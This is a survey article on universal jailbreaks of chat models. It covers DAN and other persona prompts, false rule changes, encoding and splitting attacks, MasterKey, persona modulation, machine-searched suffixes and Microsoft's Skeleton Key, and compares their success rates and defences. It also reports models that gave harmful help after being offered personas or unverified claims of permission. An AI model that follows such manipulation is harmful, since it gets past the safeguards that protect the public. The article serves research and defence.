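# Master-key jailbreaks: role and instruction manipulation of language models, and how it compares with encoding and splitting attacks

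## What a master-key jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training, or its operator's safeguards, would normally prevent. A master-key jailbreak, which researchers more often call a universal jailbreak, is a single prompt or pattern that works across many forbidden requests with little or no change. The user keeps the surrounding text and swaps in a new request each time. Many of the best-known examples give the model a role to play or tell it that its rules have changed. Other attacks instead disguise the request itself, by encoding it or splitting it into pieces.

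### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At this point it continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to withhold anything. Developers then train it on example conversations so that it follows instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, they usually adjust it using human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the standard methods for making a model helpful and safe, and notes that models can still produce unsafe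 content afterwards.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. It changes how the model tends to respond but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak depends on that knowledge, because getting past the refusal is useful only if the model can answer the request.

The operator of a chat service can add rules in a system message, which the model receives before the user writes anything. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research; Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises how several vendors rank the text a model reads. The model trainer's hard rules come first, followed by the platform's instructions, the developer's and then the user's. Web pages, retrieved documents and the output of software tools have no authority. But everything below the trainer's rules reaches the model as one run of text, and the model follows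 the ranking only as far as training has taught it to.

Many companies also run safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic. One reads the user's input. The other estimates, after each token the main model writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the output once its score passes a threshold. Developers choose where to set such a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately makes its cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

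A refusal in a commercial product can come from the model or from a separate classifier, and a prompt that gets past one may fail against the other. A success rate measured on the model alone therefore does not apply to a product built on it.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the usual attacker

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak robustness (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally defines a jailbreak. The attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would refuse and applies a transformation *T* to produce the jailbreak prompt *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a human or automated judge finds that the response *M*(*T*(*P*)) fulfils *P*. The judge compares the response with *P* because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. In these terms, a master key is a single *T* that works for many different requests *P*.

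MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, uses a wider definition that also covers attackers who modify a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Most of the research literature assumes a weaker attacker, who controls only the prompt. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, assumes an attacker who sends a single message, sees the response, and has no access to the weights or the system message. Xu and colleagues' "black-box" attacker also works only through the model's inputs and outputs, but can watch it refuse, rewrite the prompt and try again. This adaptive attacker is considerably stronger. Xu and colleagues also consider "white-box" attackers, who can inspect the model's internals and use them to search for a prompt that works.

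Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, though people often use one term for the other, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas a typical prompt injection targets the user through hostile text in a third party's content. For example, an assistant that reads someone's email might obey an instruction in one of the messages to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address.

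Usage varies somewhat. Damianakis and Psounis call that case indirect injection, and also recognise direct injection, in which the user types the hostile text. They define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training, and an injection as an attack that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. For example, a customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, since the attack doesn't involve safety training. The two categories overlap when a user overrides a system message to obtain content that the model has learned to refuse. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) excludes indirect injection from its jailbreak taxonomy.

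### Three senses of "universal"

An attack can work across requests, work across models, or keep working over time. Writers use "universal" loosely for any of these properties, and an attack can have one without the others.

A master-key jailbreak works across many different requests. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past safeguards "on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draws out detailed harmful information. The danger they have in mind is a person without scientific training who wants to carry out a long and dangerous procedure. That person needs help at many steps, cannot check the answers and gains little from generalities, so a prompt that works on one question in ten is not enough. The definition gives no numerical cut-off, and it applies within a domain, so a prompt that worked on every question about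 chemical weapons and none about hacking would still qualify.

Anthropic applied the same idea to cybersecurity in 2026, when it released its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reserves "universal" for a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. It calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and minor if it reaches only into the safety margin. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic scores breadth separately from the capability an attacker gains, the effort needed to mount an attack and the ease of finding the technique. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide goes into the lowest band, however broad it is.

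An attack transfers if it succeeds against a model it was not developed on. Maple and colleagues report that attacks tuned to one model or model family do not always transfer to the more varied set of models in their benchmark.

Durability depends on the defender as much as on the prompt. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A company can do this for a model it hosts, but not for an open-weight model, because it has no control over the copies people download. A prompt tuned to an open-weight model might unlock almost everything the model would otherwise refuse, and keep working for as long as anyone runs that version. Such a prompt would be a durable master key in the first sense, even if it didn't transfer to any other model.

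### Four families of attack

A harmless example shows how the main families of attack differ. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how stage magicians do their tricks, and a user wants to know how a magician appears to saw a person in half. The model refuses if the user asks directly.

Role manipulation gives the model a persona, fiction or setting in which refusing would be out of character. For example, the user might ask the model to play an old magician teaching his secrets to an apprentice.

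In instruction manipulation, the user tells the model that its rules have been changed, extended or suspended, or that other instructions take priority over them. For example, the user might claim that the ban on explaining tricks has ended or does not apply in this conversation.

In an encoding attack, the user writes the question in a cipher, code, rare language or altered spelling that the model can still read. This changes how the question about the saw is written but not its meaning.

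A splitting attack breaks the question into harmless-looking pieces and leads the model to put them back together. The user might ask about the shape of the box, then how tightly a person can curl up, then what the audience can see, and finally ask for one account that combines the answers.

Role and instruction manipulation work well as master keys because the scene or false rule need not mention the request, so an attacker can reuse it for other requests. For example, the old magician can be asked to explain a vanishing coin instead of the saw trick. A cipher is also reusable because it can encode any sentence. Splitting usually takes new work for each request because the pieces depend on what the attacker wants to know, although software can do that work.

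Published taxonomies draw the lines in other places. Giarrusso and colleagues sort attacks into seven families by the main way they get past safeguards. Damianakis and Psounis, whose subject is injection, use six classes according to which part of the text the attacker changes, such as its apparent source or the reason it gives for complying. Xu and colleagues have seven types, several of which reflect how the attacker produces the prompt. The four families end up in different places in each scheme:

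| Family | Giarrusso and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role manipulation | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Scenario framing | Strategy-based |
| Instruction manipulation | Mostly privilege escalation | Instruction manipulation, structural spoofing or scenario framing | No class of its own |
| Encoding | Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation | Mostly flaw-based |
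| Splitting | Mostly cognitive overload | Obfuscation | Strategy-based |

Splitting is the hardest attack to classify. One scheme groups it with encoding and another with personas. A false claim that the model is running in a special mode is also hard to classify. Giarrusso and colleagues treat it as privilege escalation, while Damianakis and Psounis group it with personas, as a change to the situation in which the model acts.

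Other papers classify attacks by cause or purpose. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them by the weakness in training that they exploit. Two of its headings, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, are also the names of the leading hypotheses about why jailbreaks work. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) group attacks by the attacker's objective, which would put all four families under one heading, safety and jailbreak attacks.

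Real attacks also mix families. A persona prompt often includes a claim that the old rules no longer apply, and may also contain an encoded request. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, 38.3% fell into a single class, and the median template combined two classes and three techniques. Those templates were mainly prompt injections, so the exact figures may differ for jailbreaks.

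Researchers differ on how to classify attacks that mix techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues let an annotator record several techniques for one conversation, and the *Domain-Based Taxonomy* has a separate class for mixed attacks. Maple and colleagues require exactly one category per prompt, arguing that overlapping categories make annotators disagree and comparisons unstable. Their rule makes a benchmark easier to repeat, but a success rate reported for "role-play" can then include the effect of anything else in the prompt.

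### Attack success rate and baseline rate

The attack success rate is the share of requests that get answers judged to break the rules when a jailbreak is used. The baseline rate is the same share when the requests are asked plainly. Suppose a model gives rule-breaking answers to 10 of 200 forbidden requests asked plainly, for a baseline rate of 5%. With a jailbreak, it gives rule-breaking answers to 70 of the same 200, for an attack success rate of 35%. The jailbreak has added 30 percentage points, a difference that Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap.

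Their benchmark shows how misleading the attack success rate can be without a baseline. They tested eight open-weight models with eleven attacks. Under attack, the models gave improper answers to 16.67% of requests about violent crime and 17.67% of requests for sexual content. When the same kinds of requests were made plainly, the rates were 1.56% and 20.31%. The attacks therefore made improper answers much more common for violent crime and slightly less common for sexual content. Each baseline comes from only 24 requests put to eight models, so the 1.56% is three improper answers out of 192.

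Both rates depend on which answers are judged improper, and researchers disagree about where to draw that line. Both are also averages, so they may not show whether an attack is a master key. An attack success rate of 50% could mean that a prompt always works on half of the requests and never on the rest, or that it works on every request about half the time. In the first case, the attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed request. In the second, if the attempts are independent, five tries at any request have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of producing at least one improper answer.

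## Jailbreak prompts collected from users and attackers

### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known master-key jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a persona that ChatGPT users began sharing in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release. In *Breaking ChatGPT*, Getahun (2023) interviewed its creator, an electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider. He said the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. Other users were making deliberately evil versions of ChatGPT, and he wanted a neutral one that would just ignore its preset restrictions.

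A DAN prompt gives the model the role of another AI that has escaped the usual limits. It also sets rules, including that OpenAI's policies do not bind this AI and that it must not drop the role. Answers must be in DAN's voice and follow a set pattern. The prompt therefore combines role manipulation with instruction manipulation.

Other users soon revised it. According to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December and DAN 3.0 on 9 January 2023, around the time OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks. DAN 5.0 followed on 4 February and added a penalty system in which the character started with 35 tokens, lost four for each refusal and would cease to exist at zero. Its author believed this could frighten the chatbot into saying almost anything. When Vice tried the persona that month, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but then refused two requests while still in character.

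The idea behind DAN outlasted the prompt's early versions. In a student challenge at Sapienza University, Giarrusso and colleagues measured a 31.8% success rate for DAN, excluding one unusually easy task.

### What people shared in 2023

Fortune (2023) described an early website, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied prompt sharing on a much larger scale in *Do Anything Now*, gathering 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly on the basis of users' labels.

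Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, which suggests that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites about 23 days later. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections therefore get such prompts late and miss any that stay private.

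The team then grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 "communities". About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The large ones lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread community, which stopped circulating after October 2023. Another large community consisted of prompts telling ChatGPT that it was running in a special developer mode. These prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 for the DAN community.

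Most of the eleven largest communities relied on a persona, a fiction or a false statement about the rules, and none that Shen and colleagues describe relied mainly on a cipher or splitting. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, found much the same in 448 prompts from similar places. In 218, the user asked the model to simulate a different or unlocked AI, and another 141 used other kinds of role play. Only 42 relied mainly on changing the form of the answer, for example by asking for it in an uncommon language or as program code.

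This doesn't show that encoding and splitting were rare in use, because people visit these sites to find text they can reuse, and requests split up by hand are seldom reusable. Grouping prompts by shared wording also favours fixed scripts. The collections leave out failures too, since Yu and colleagues discarded prompts with negative votes, and users have little reason to post a prompt that didn't work.

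Many of the prompts labelled as jailbreaks were not master keys either. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) checked 2,674 distinct prompts with that label from Shen and colleagues' dataset. They set aside 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, often long stories written to get explicit content out of a model. They confirmed 866 as reusable jailbreaks with no request attached, plus 72 that already contained one, so about 35% of the prompts were universal.

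### How well the collected prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven largest communities. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked each question five times with each prompt. They tested six models on the resulting 107,250 samples (13 × 30 × 5 × 55). A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the topic was not enough.

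| Model | Asked plainly | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Five prompts reached a 95% attack success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Users had written most of the prompts for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked on models from other developers. By 2023 standards these were master keys, because they also worked across requests.

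The averages are less impressive when compared with how often the models answered without a jailbreak. On PaLM 2, the typical prompt added less than three percentage points to that baseline. Some of the 13 scenarios, such as political lobbying and legal advice, covered questions that the models mostly answered anyway. Jailbreaks reduced GPT-3.5's answer rate on lobbying from 96.7% to 89.6%, because under some personas the model treated the question as outside its role. For illegal activity, they raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, and the best prompt reached 100%.

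Yu and colleagues found much lower success rates on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, with category averages of 20% to 29%, even though they counted any reply other than a refusal as a success. Differences in the questions probably explain some of the gap between their results and those of Shen and colleagues, and the two teams may also have tested different versions of the models. The popularity of the prompts that Shen and colleagues chose does not explain it, since 129 prompts from their smaller communities still averaged 64.4% on GPT-3.5.

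Yu and colleagues found four prompts with average success rates above 50% across all their questions and all three models. When they edited the strongest one, changing the characters' names made little difference, but removing either the description of the persona as unethical or the ban on refusing cut its success rate almost in half.

### The November 2023 patch

OpenAI kept older versions of GPT-3.5 available, so Shen and colleagues could run the same prompts on three versions. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. On that last version, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The success rate of the most effective prompt fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

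When asked the same questions plainly, the model answered 41.6% of them, almost the same as in March, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused to say what 1 + 1 was when that question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The arithmetic refusal suggests that this safeguard reacted to the familiar wording around a question rather than the question itself.

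They then tested whether rewording the prompts would get past the patch. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the best result to 60.0%, paraphrasing with a language model raised it to as much as 71.4%, and adding random typing errors to a tenth of the words raised it to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered less, reaching 38.8% at most. On average, it took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's score after the patch. The patch therefore stopped people who copied a prompt exactly but was much weaker against people who altered it.

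Less popular prompts also survived better. Three from the smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version.

The slow change in shared prompts helps defenders. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks from early 2023. Left unchanged, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own past decisions was enough to keep up with new jailbreaks. However, they had to estimate each prompt's use from its votes on Jailbreak Chat, and they assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

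### What happened when people wrote their own

To study how people write jailbreak prompts, which collections of finished prompts don't show, Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT and asked them to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices, and the other half had more experience with jailbreaks. Participants could try as often as they liked, and half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

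Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 experts tried asking the model directly, and every attempt failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Experts mostly imitated known jailbreaks and often reused names such as DAN. Novices who had never seen a jailbreak invented similar personas and pretexts, along with some new ones. Everyone who presented the fake story as a way to protect people got at least one detailed answer.

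Experts generally did better, and some novices never succeeded. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Failure was common. The researchers later reused 766 failed attempts from the study, more than eight per participant. A program that had a language model repeatedly rewrite these prompts turned 729 of them into successes. The successful prompts alone don't show how many attempts came before them.

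The task was also fairly easy. In the same team's tests of collected prompts, requests for misinformation had the highest success rate in every category of attack. The result shows that ordinary people could jailbreak a 2023 model for this purpose, but it is weak evidence of whether they could get help with something more dangerous.

### Users since 2023

Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks grew from about 13,000 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to about 141,000 by the time of *Dark LLMs* (2025). *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 228 chatbot users, roughly a quarter of those asked, said they had jailbroken a chatbot. They cited three reasons about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about the limits, and a wish for specific information.

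Shared prompts seem to work less well than they used to. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, rewrote them in 71 ways and tried them on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. The models refused 52.9% and gave partial or ambiguous answers to 44.9%. The success rate is far lower than in 2023, but the figures are not directly comparable, because some of the rewrites may have broken prompts that worked in their original form, and Shen and colleagues had no separate category for partial answers.

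Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analyzed logs of 2.2 million ordinary chatbot conversations and counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones. The attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversation, and the models' answers became less toxic after updates in mid-2023.

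These numbers are hard to use because of how the study defined success. It counted a jailbreak as successful if software rated both the user's messages and the model's answers as toxic. An exchange of insults could qualify, and a polite request for help with a crime might not, so the ratio of one success to two failures is not an attack success rate in the usual sense.

### Logs from attackers' machines

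Forum users and survey respondents are mostly not criminals. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what people in the cybercrime underground said about AI, using a database of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption from it. Low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and the researchers thought the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack was overstated. They also saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting harm.

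In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, published a less reassuring analysis based on what attackers had typed. It had recovered prompt logs from machines running AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. A Talos researcher told Axios that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

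Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some attackers said they owned the systems they were targeting. Others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. One operator used a model to get into live surveillance-camera feeds while telling it that the work was part of a contest. In another case, a model called a bulk-mail scheme "phishing-adjacent", then dropped its objection when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own former users.

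These claims are a plain form of instruction manipulation, and they can also serve as master keys. One fraudster saved a statement to the model's long-term memory saying that every target was approved in advance and that the model should not refuse on ethical grounds. The statement then applied to every later session.

Attackers also succeeded with splitting. The operators of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus divided their campaigns among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow task and neutrally worded instructions, so that no agent had the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign of refusals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* led with this technique. Talos put more emphasis on claims of permission, but it published no counts showing which method was more common or more successful.

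It also did not publish a refusal rate, and its cases include quite a few refusals. One model turned down a request to attack a production website and asked for written authorisation. Another began resisting a man who was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after giving him a working version. A Spanish-speaking attacker, whose AI agent had the persona of a criminal hacker, spent a long time arguing with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one.

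Talos saw only attackers who were careless enough to expose their logs. Someone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little to find, and a careful attacker might have left nothing. The lack of elaborate encoding in these logs shows that many attackers did not need it, but more careful attackers may have used methods that Talos did not see.

In some cases, Talos could not tell whether the person was an attacker, because security professionals make the same requests and describe them in the same way. One set of logs appeared to come from a legitimate researcher working within the rules of a real bug bounty. Although a DAN prompt is recognisable from its text, a model usually has no way to check whether a claim of permission is true.

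## Master-key attacks announced by researchers and companies

Academic groups and security companies have also announced their own jailbreaks, often under memorable names. Most of these announcements list the models attacked, which forum posts rarely do. Some also include success rates and describe how the researchers measured them.

### MasterKey

MasterKey is a system that rewrites existing jailbreaks to produce many new ones, not a single prompt as its name suggests. Deng, Liu and colleagues described it in *MASTERKEY*, a paper presented at a security conference in early 2024. They first tested 85 prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website and earlier research on four chatbots: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Their 20 questions covered illegal acts, harmful or abusive content, breaches of privacy and adult content, which all four services normally refused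 to help with. The researchers read the responses themselves and counted any attempt to answer as a success, without checking whether the answer was accurate.

The collected prompts succeeded in 21.12% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but 0.40% on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat. (The paper gives a total of 68,000 queries, but its counts and percentages fit a total of 27,200.) Microsoft had built Bing Chat on GPT-4, so its lower rate suggests that Microsoft's own additions were stopping most of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-4.

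To find out how Bard and Bing Chat blocked the prompts, the team timed their refusals. A chatbot writes one token at a time, so a slow refusal suggests that it had already written a lot of text before something stopped it. When a forbidden question followed a harmless one, the refusal took about as long as two ordinary answers, so the services had apparently not screened the message before starting to answer. When the forbidden question came first, the refusal arrived much sooner. In the test with the longest answers, Bard took 1.3 seconds instead of 10.5. Deng and colleagues inferred, without access to the systems' internals, that both services checked their output as they wrote it, partly by looking for banned words.

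They then wrote a prompt that worked on all four chatbots by combining an amoral persona with altered spelling that a word filter would miss. It therefore mixed role manipulation with encoding. Using this prompt and the collected ones, they trained Vicuna, an open-weight model, to reword jailbreaks, and rewarded it for wordings that worked on more questions and more chatbots. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 reword the collected prompts without special training. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the success rates were:

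| Chatbot | Collected prompts | Reworded by GPT-4 | Reworded by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |
| All four | 7.33% | 11.5% | 21.58% |

MasterKey made the largest relative difference on Bard and Bing Chat. The encoding may explain this more than better personas do, because those two services seemed to filter words. The researchers tested the system with parts of its training removed, but did not test it without the encoding.

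Only 26.05% of the 850 prompts that MasterKey generated ever succeeded, and a small number of very effective ones accounted for much of the overall success rate. In a small test on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 20 prompts translated into Chinese succeeded 6.45% of the time. The team kept that test small partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts.

Deng and colleagues did not release their full set of prompts. They reported their findings to the chatbot providers, and NTU Singapore, the university where several of them worked, said they did so immediately. The paper recommends that companies screen inputs as well as outputs, but does not describe any fixes the providers made in response.

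### Persona modulation

A capable model can also write jailbreaks without being trained to do so. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write prompts based on role manipulation. For each kind of forbidden content, GPT-4 proposed characters who would be willing to produce it, then wrote prompts telling the target model to become one of them. For disinformation, one character was an aggressive propagandist. The researchers needed to write only one jailbreak themselves, to get GPT-4 to act as their assistant. An attacker can reuse the procedure, which creates separate personas for each request.

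The team tested one request from each of 43 categories of forbidden content. GPT-4 wrote 15 prompts per request, and the team collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 1,935 answers per model. The share of answers judged harmful rose from 0.23% to 42.48% on GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% on Claude 2, and from 0.23% to 35.92% on the open-weight model Vicuna-33B. Although the researchers had developed the attack on GPT-4, it transferred well to the other models and worked even better on Claude 2.

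The paper's abstract describes the GPT-4 result as a 185-fold increase. That figure is sensitive to small changes in the baseline, where only two of 860 answers (0.23%) were harmful. One more harmful answer there would have reduced the increase to about 120-fold. The rise of 42 percentage points is a better measure.

GPT-4 also judged the answers. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, they agreed with 91% of its "harmful" verdicts but found that it had missed about a third of the harmful answers. By their standard, the true success rates were probably higher than reported.

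However, the judge only had to decide whether the text contained harmful content related to the category, so an answer could meet that standard without helping anyone do anything. Many of the requests were also mild, because GPT-4 would not write very explicit ones. The disinformation request was about how someone might spread their perspective widely, and the genocide request was for thoughts on population control. A model can answer such questions harmlessly, so the low baseline does not show that it was refusing them.

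The results by category fit this reading. The attack's average success rate across the three models was 96.3% for promoting xenophobia and 80.7% for promoting sexism, where a model only has to voice a character's opinions. The rate was 23.0% for hacking, 10.4% for malware and 3.0% for theft. It was 62.2% for advice on illegal activities, but a published example from that category was only a request for unusual ways of achieving "certain goals". The experiment is good evidence that a persona changes the views a model expresses, but much weaker evidence that it gets a model to give dangerous technical help.

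The researchers got more serious material, including instructions for making methamphetamine and laundering money, when a person adjusted GPT-4's prompts and continued the conversation. They estimated that each successful attack took 10 to 30 minutes this way, compared with one to four hours without GPT-4's help. The researchers selected these examples and did not report a success rate.

The GPT-4 figure also comes from a test that gave the attacker more access than an ordinary chat user has. Shah and colleagues put the persona prompts in the system message for GPT-4 and Vicuna, and in the user's message for Claude 2, which did not support system messages. They left optional moderation filters off. Before publishing, they informed the organisations responsible for the models, and they kept the working prompts out of the paper.

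### Suffixes found by machine search

All the attacks above use text that a person can understand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a computer to search for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. The string does not need to make sense to a reader.

The researchers searched for a suffix that makes the model start its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that has begun this way tends to continue. They looked for the one suffix that minimized the negative logarithm of the probability of an agreeable opening, summed over 25 harmful requests. This value falls as the opening becomes more likely. Choosing which tokens to change requires white-box access, so the researchers ran the search on open-weight models and then tried the resulting suffixes on commercial ones.

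The suffixes were master keys on the models used for the search. A suffix developed on Vicuna-7B worked on 98 of 100 new requests, and one developed on Llama 2 7B Chat worked on 84. A response counted as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and deciding this sometimes took human judgement.

For the transfer tests, the team summed the totals from several open-weight models and used 388 new requests. The table shows the results for one suffix developed on four Vicuna and Guanaco models. The last column counts a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked, one of which joined the other three.

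| Model | Asked plainly | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is for an attacker who tries four keys in turn. PaLM 2's figures also favor the attack, because the researchers generated eight answers each time and counted a success if any complied.

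The suffixes rarely worked on Claude 2 (2.1%), but it was the most vulnerable of Shah and colleagues' three models to personas (61.03%). The two teams used different requests and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but those differences alone probably don't explain so large a gap. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, Claude 2's low rate may reflect how little it had in common with Vicuna rather than a general resistance to jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their own results.

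When a readable persona prompt stops working, its author can guess why and rewrite it. A suffix found by search is a meaningless string with no obvious way to repair it by hand, so the attacker has to run the search again. A search can also go on too long. In one run, the suffix kept improving on the open-weight models while its success on other models began to fall.

An attacker can combine the two approaches. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, leaving the suffix attached. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked, so the rates in the table understate what a person could achieve with a little effort.

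Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and released their code.

### Skeleton Key

In June 2024, Microsoft announced an attack that came much closer to the popular idea of a master key. It had first presented the attack at its Build conference as "Master Key". *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a conversation that persuades a model to add to its rules instead of dropping them. The new rule tells the model to give a warning and then answer where it would previously have refused. The user supports this with a claim about who they are and why they need uncensored answers. This is instruction manipulation, and it resembles the claims of permission that Cisco Talos later found in attackers' logs.

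Once a model accepted the new rule, the user could ask for forbidden content directly. Microsoft contrasted this with attacks that require indirect questions or encoding. It tested the technique in April and May 2024 and listed seven models on which it worked:

- Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct
- Google's Gemini Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo
- OpenAI's GPT-4o
- Mistral Large
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus
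- Cohere's Command R Plus

The test requests covered explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all seven models complied fully, adding only the warning.

GPT-4 was a partial exception because it resisted when the new rule came in the user's message, but not when it came in the system message. Most products built on GPT-4 do not let users write the system message, although a programmer with direct access to the model can. Microsoft took the difference in GPT-4's responses as evidence that it had learned to give the two kinds of text different authority. The difference also suggests that Shah and colleagues might have had less success with GPT-4 if they had put their personas in the user's message.

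Microsoft did not publish a success rate, the number of requests, a baseline or a method of judging the answers, so "complied fully" could describe a hundred requests per model or one from each category. Still, the claim is strong, since a single refusal from any of the seven models would contradict it. Microsoft had some reason not to exaggerate, because the problem affected its own products, but it also sells the filtering tools that the announcement recommends.

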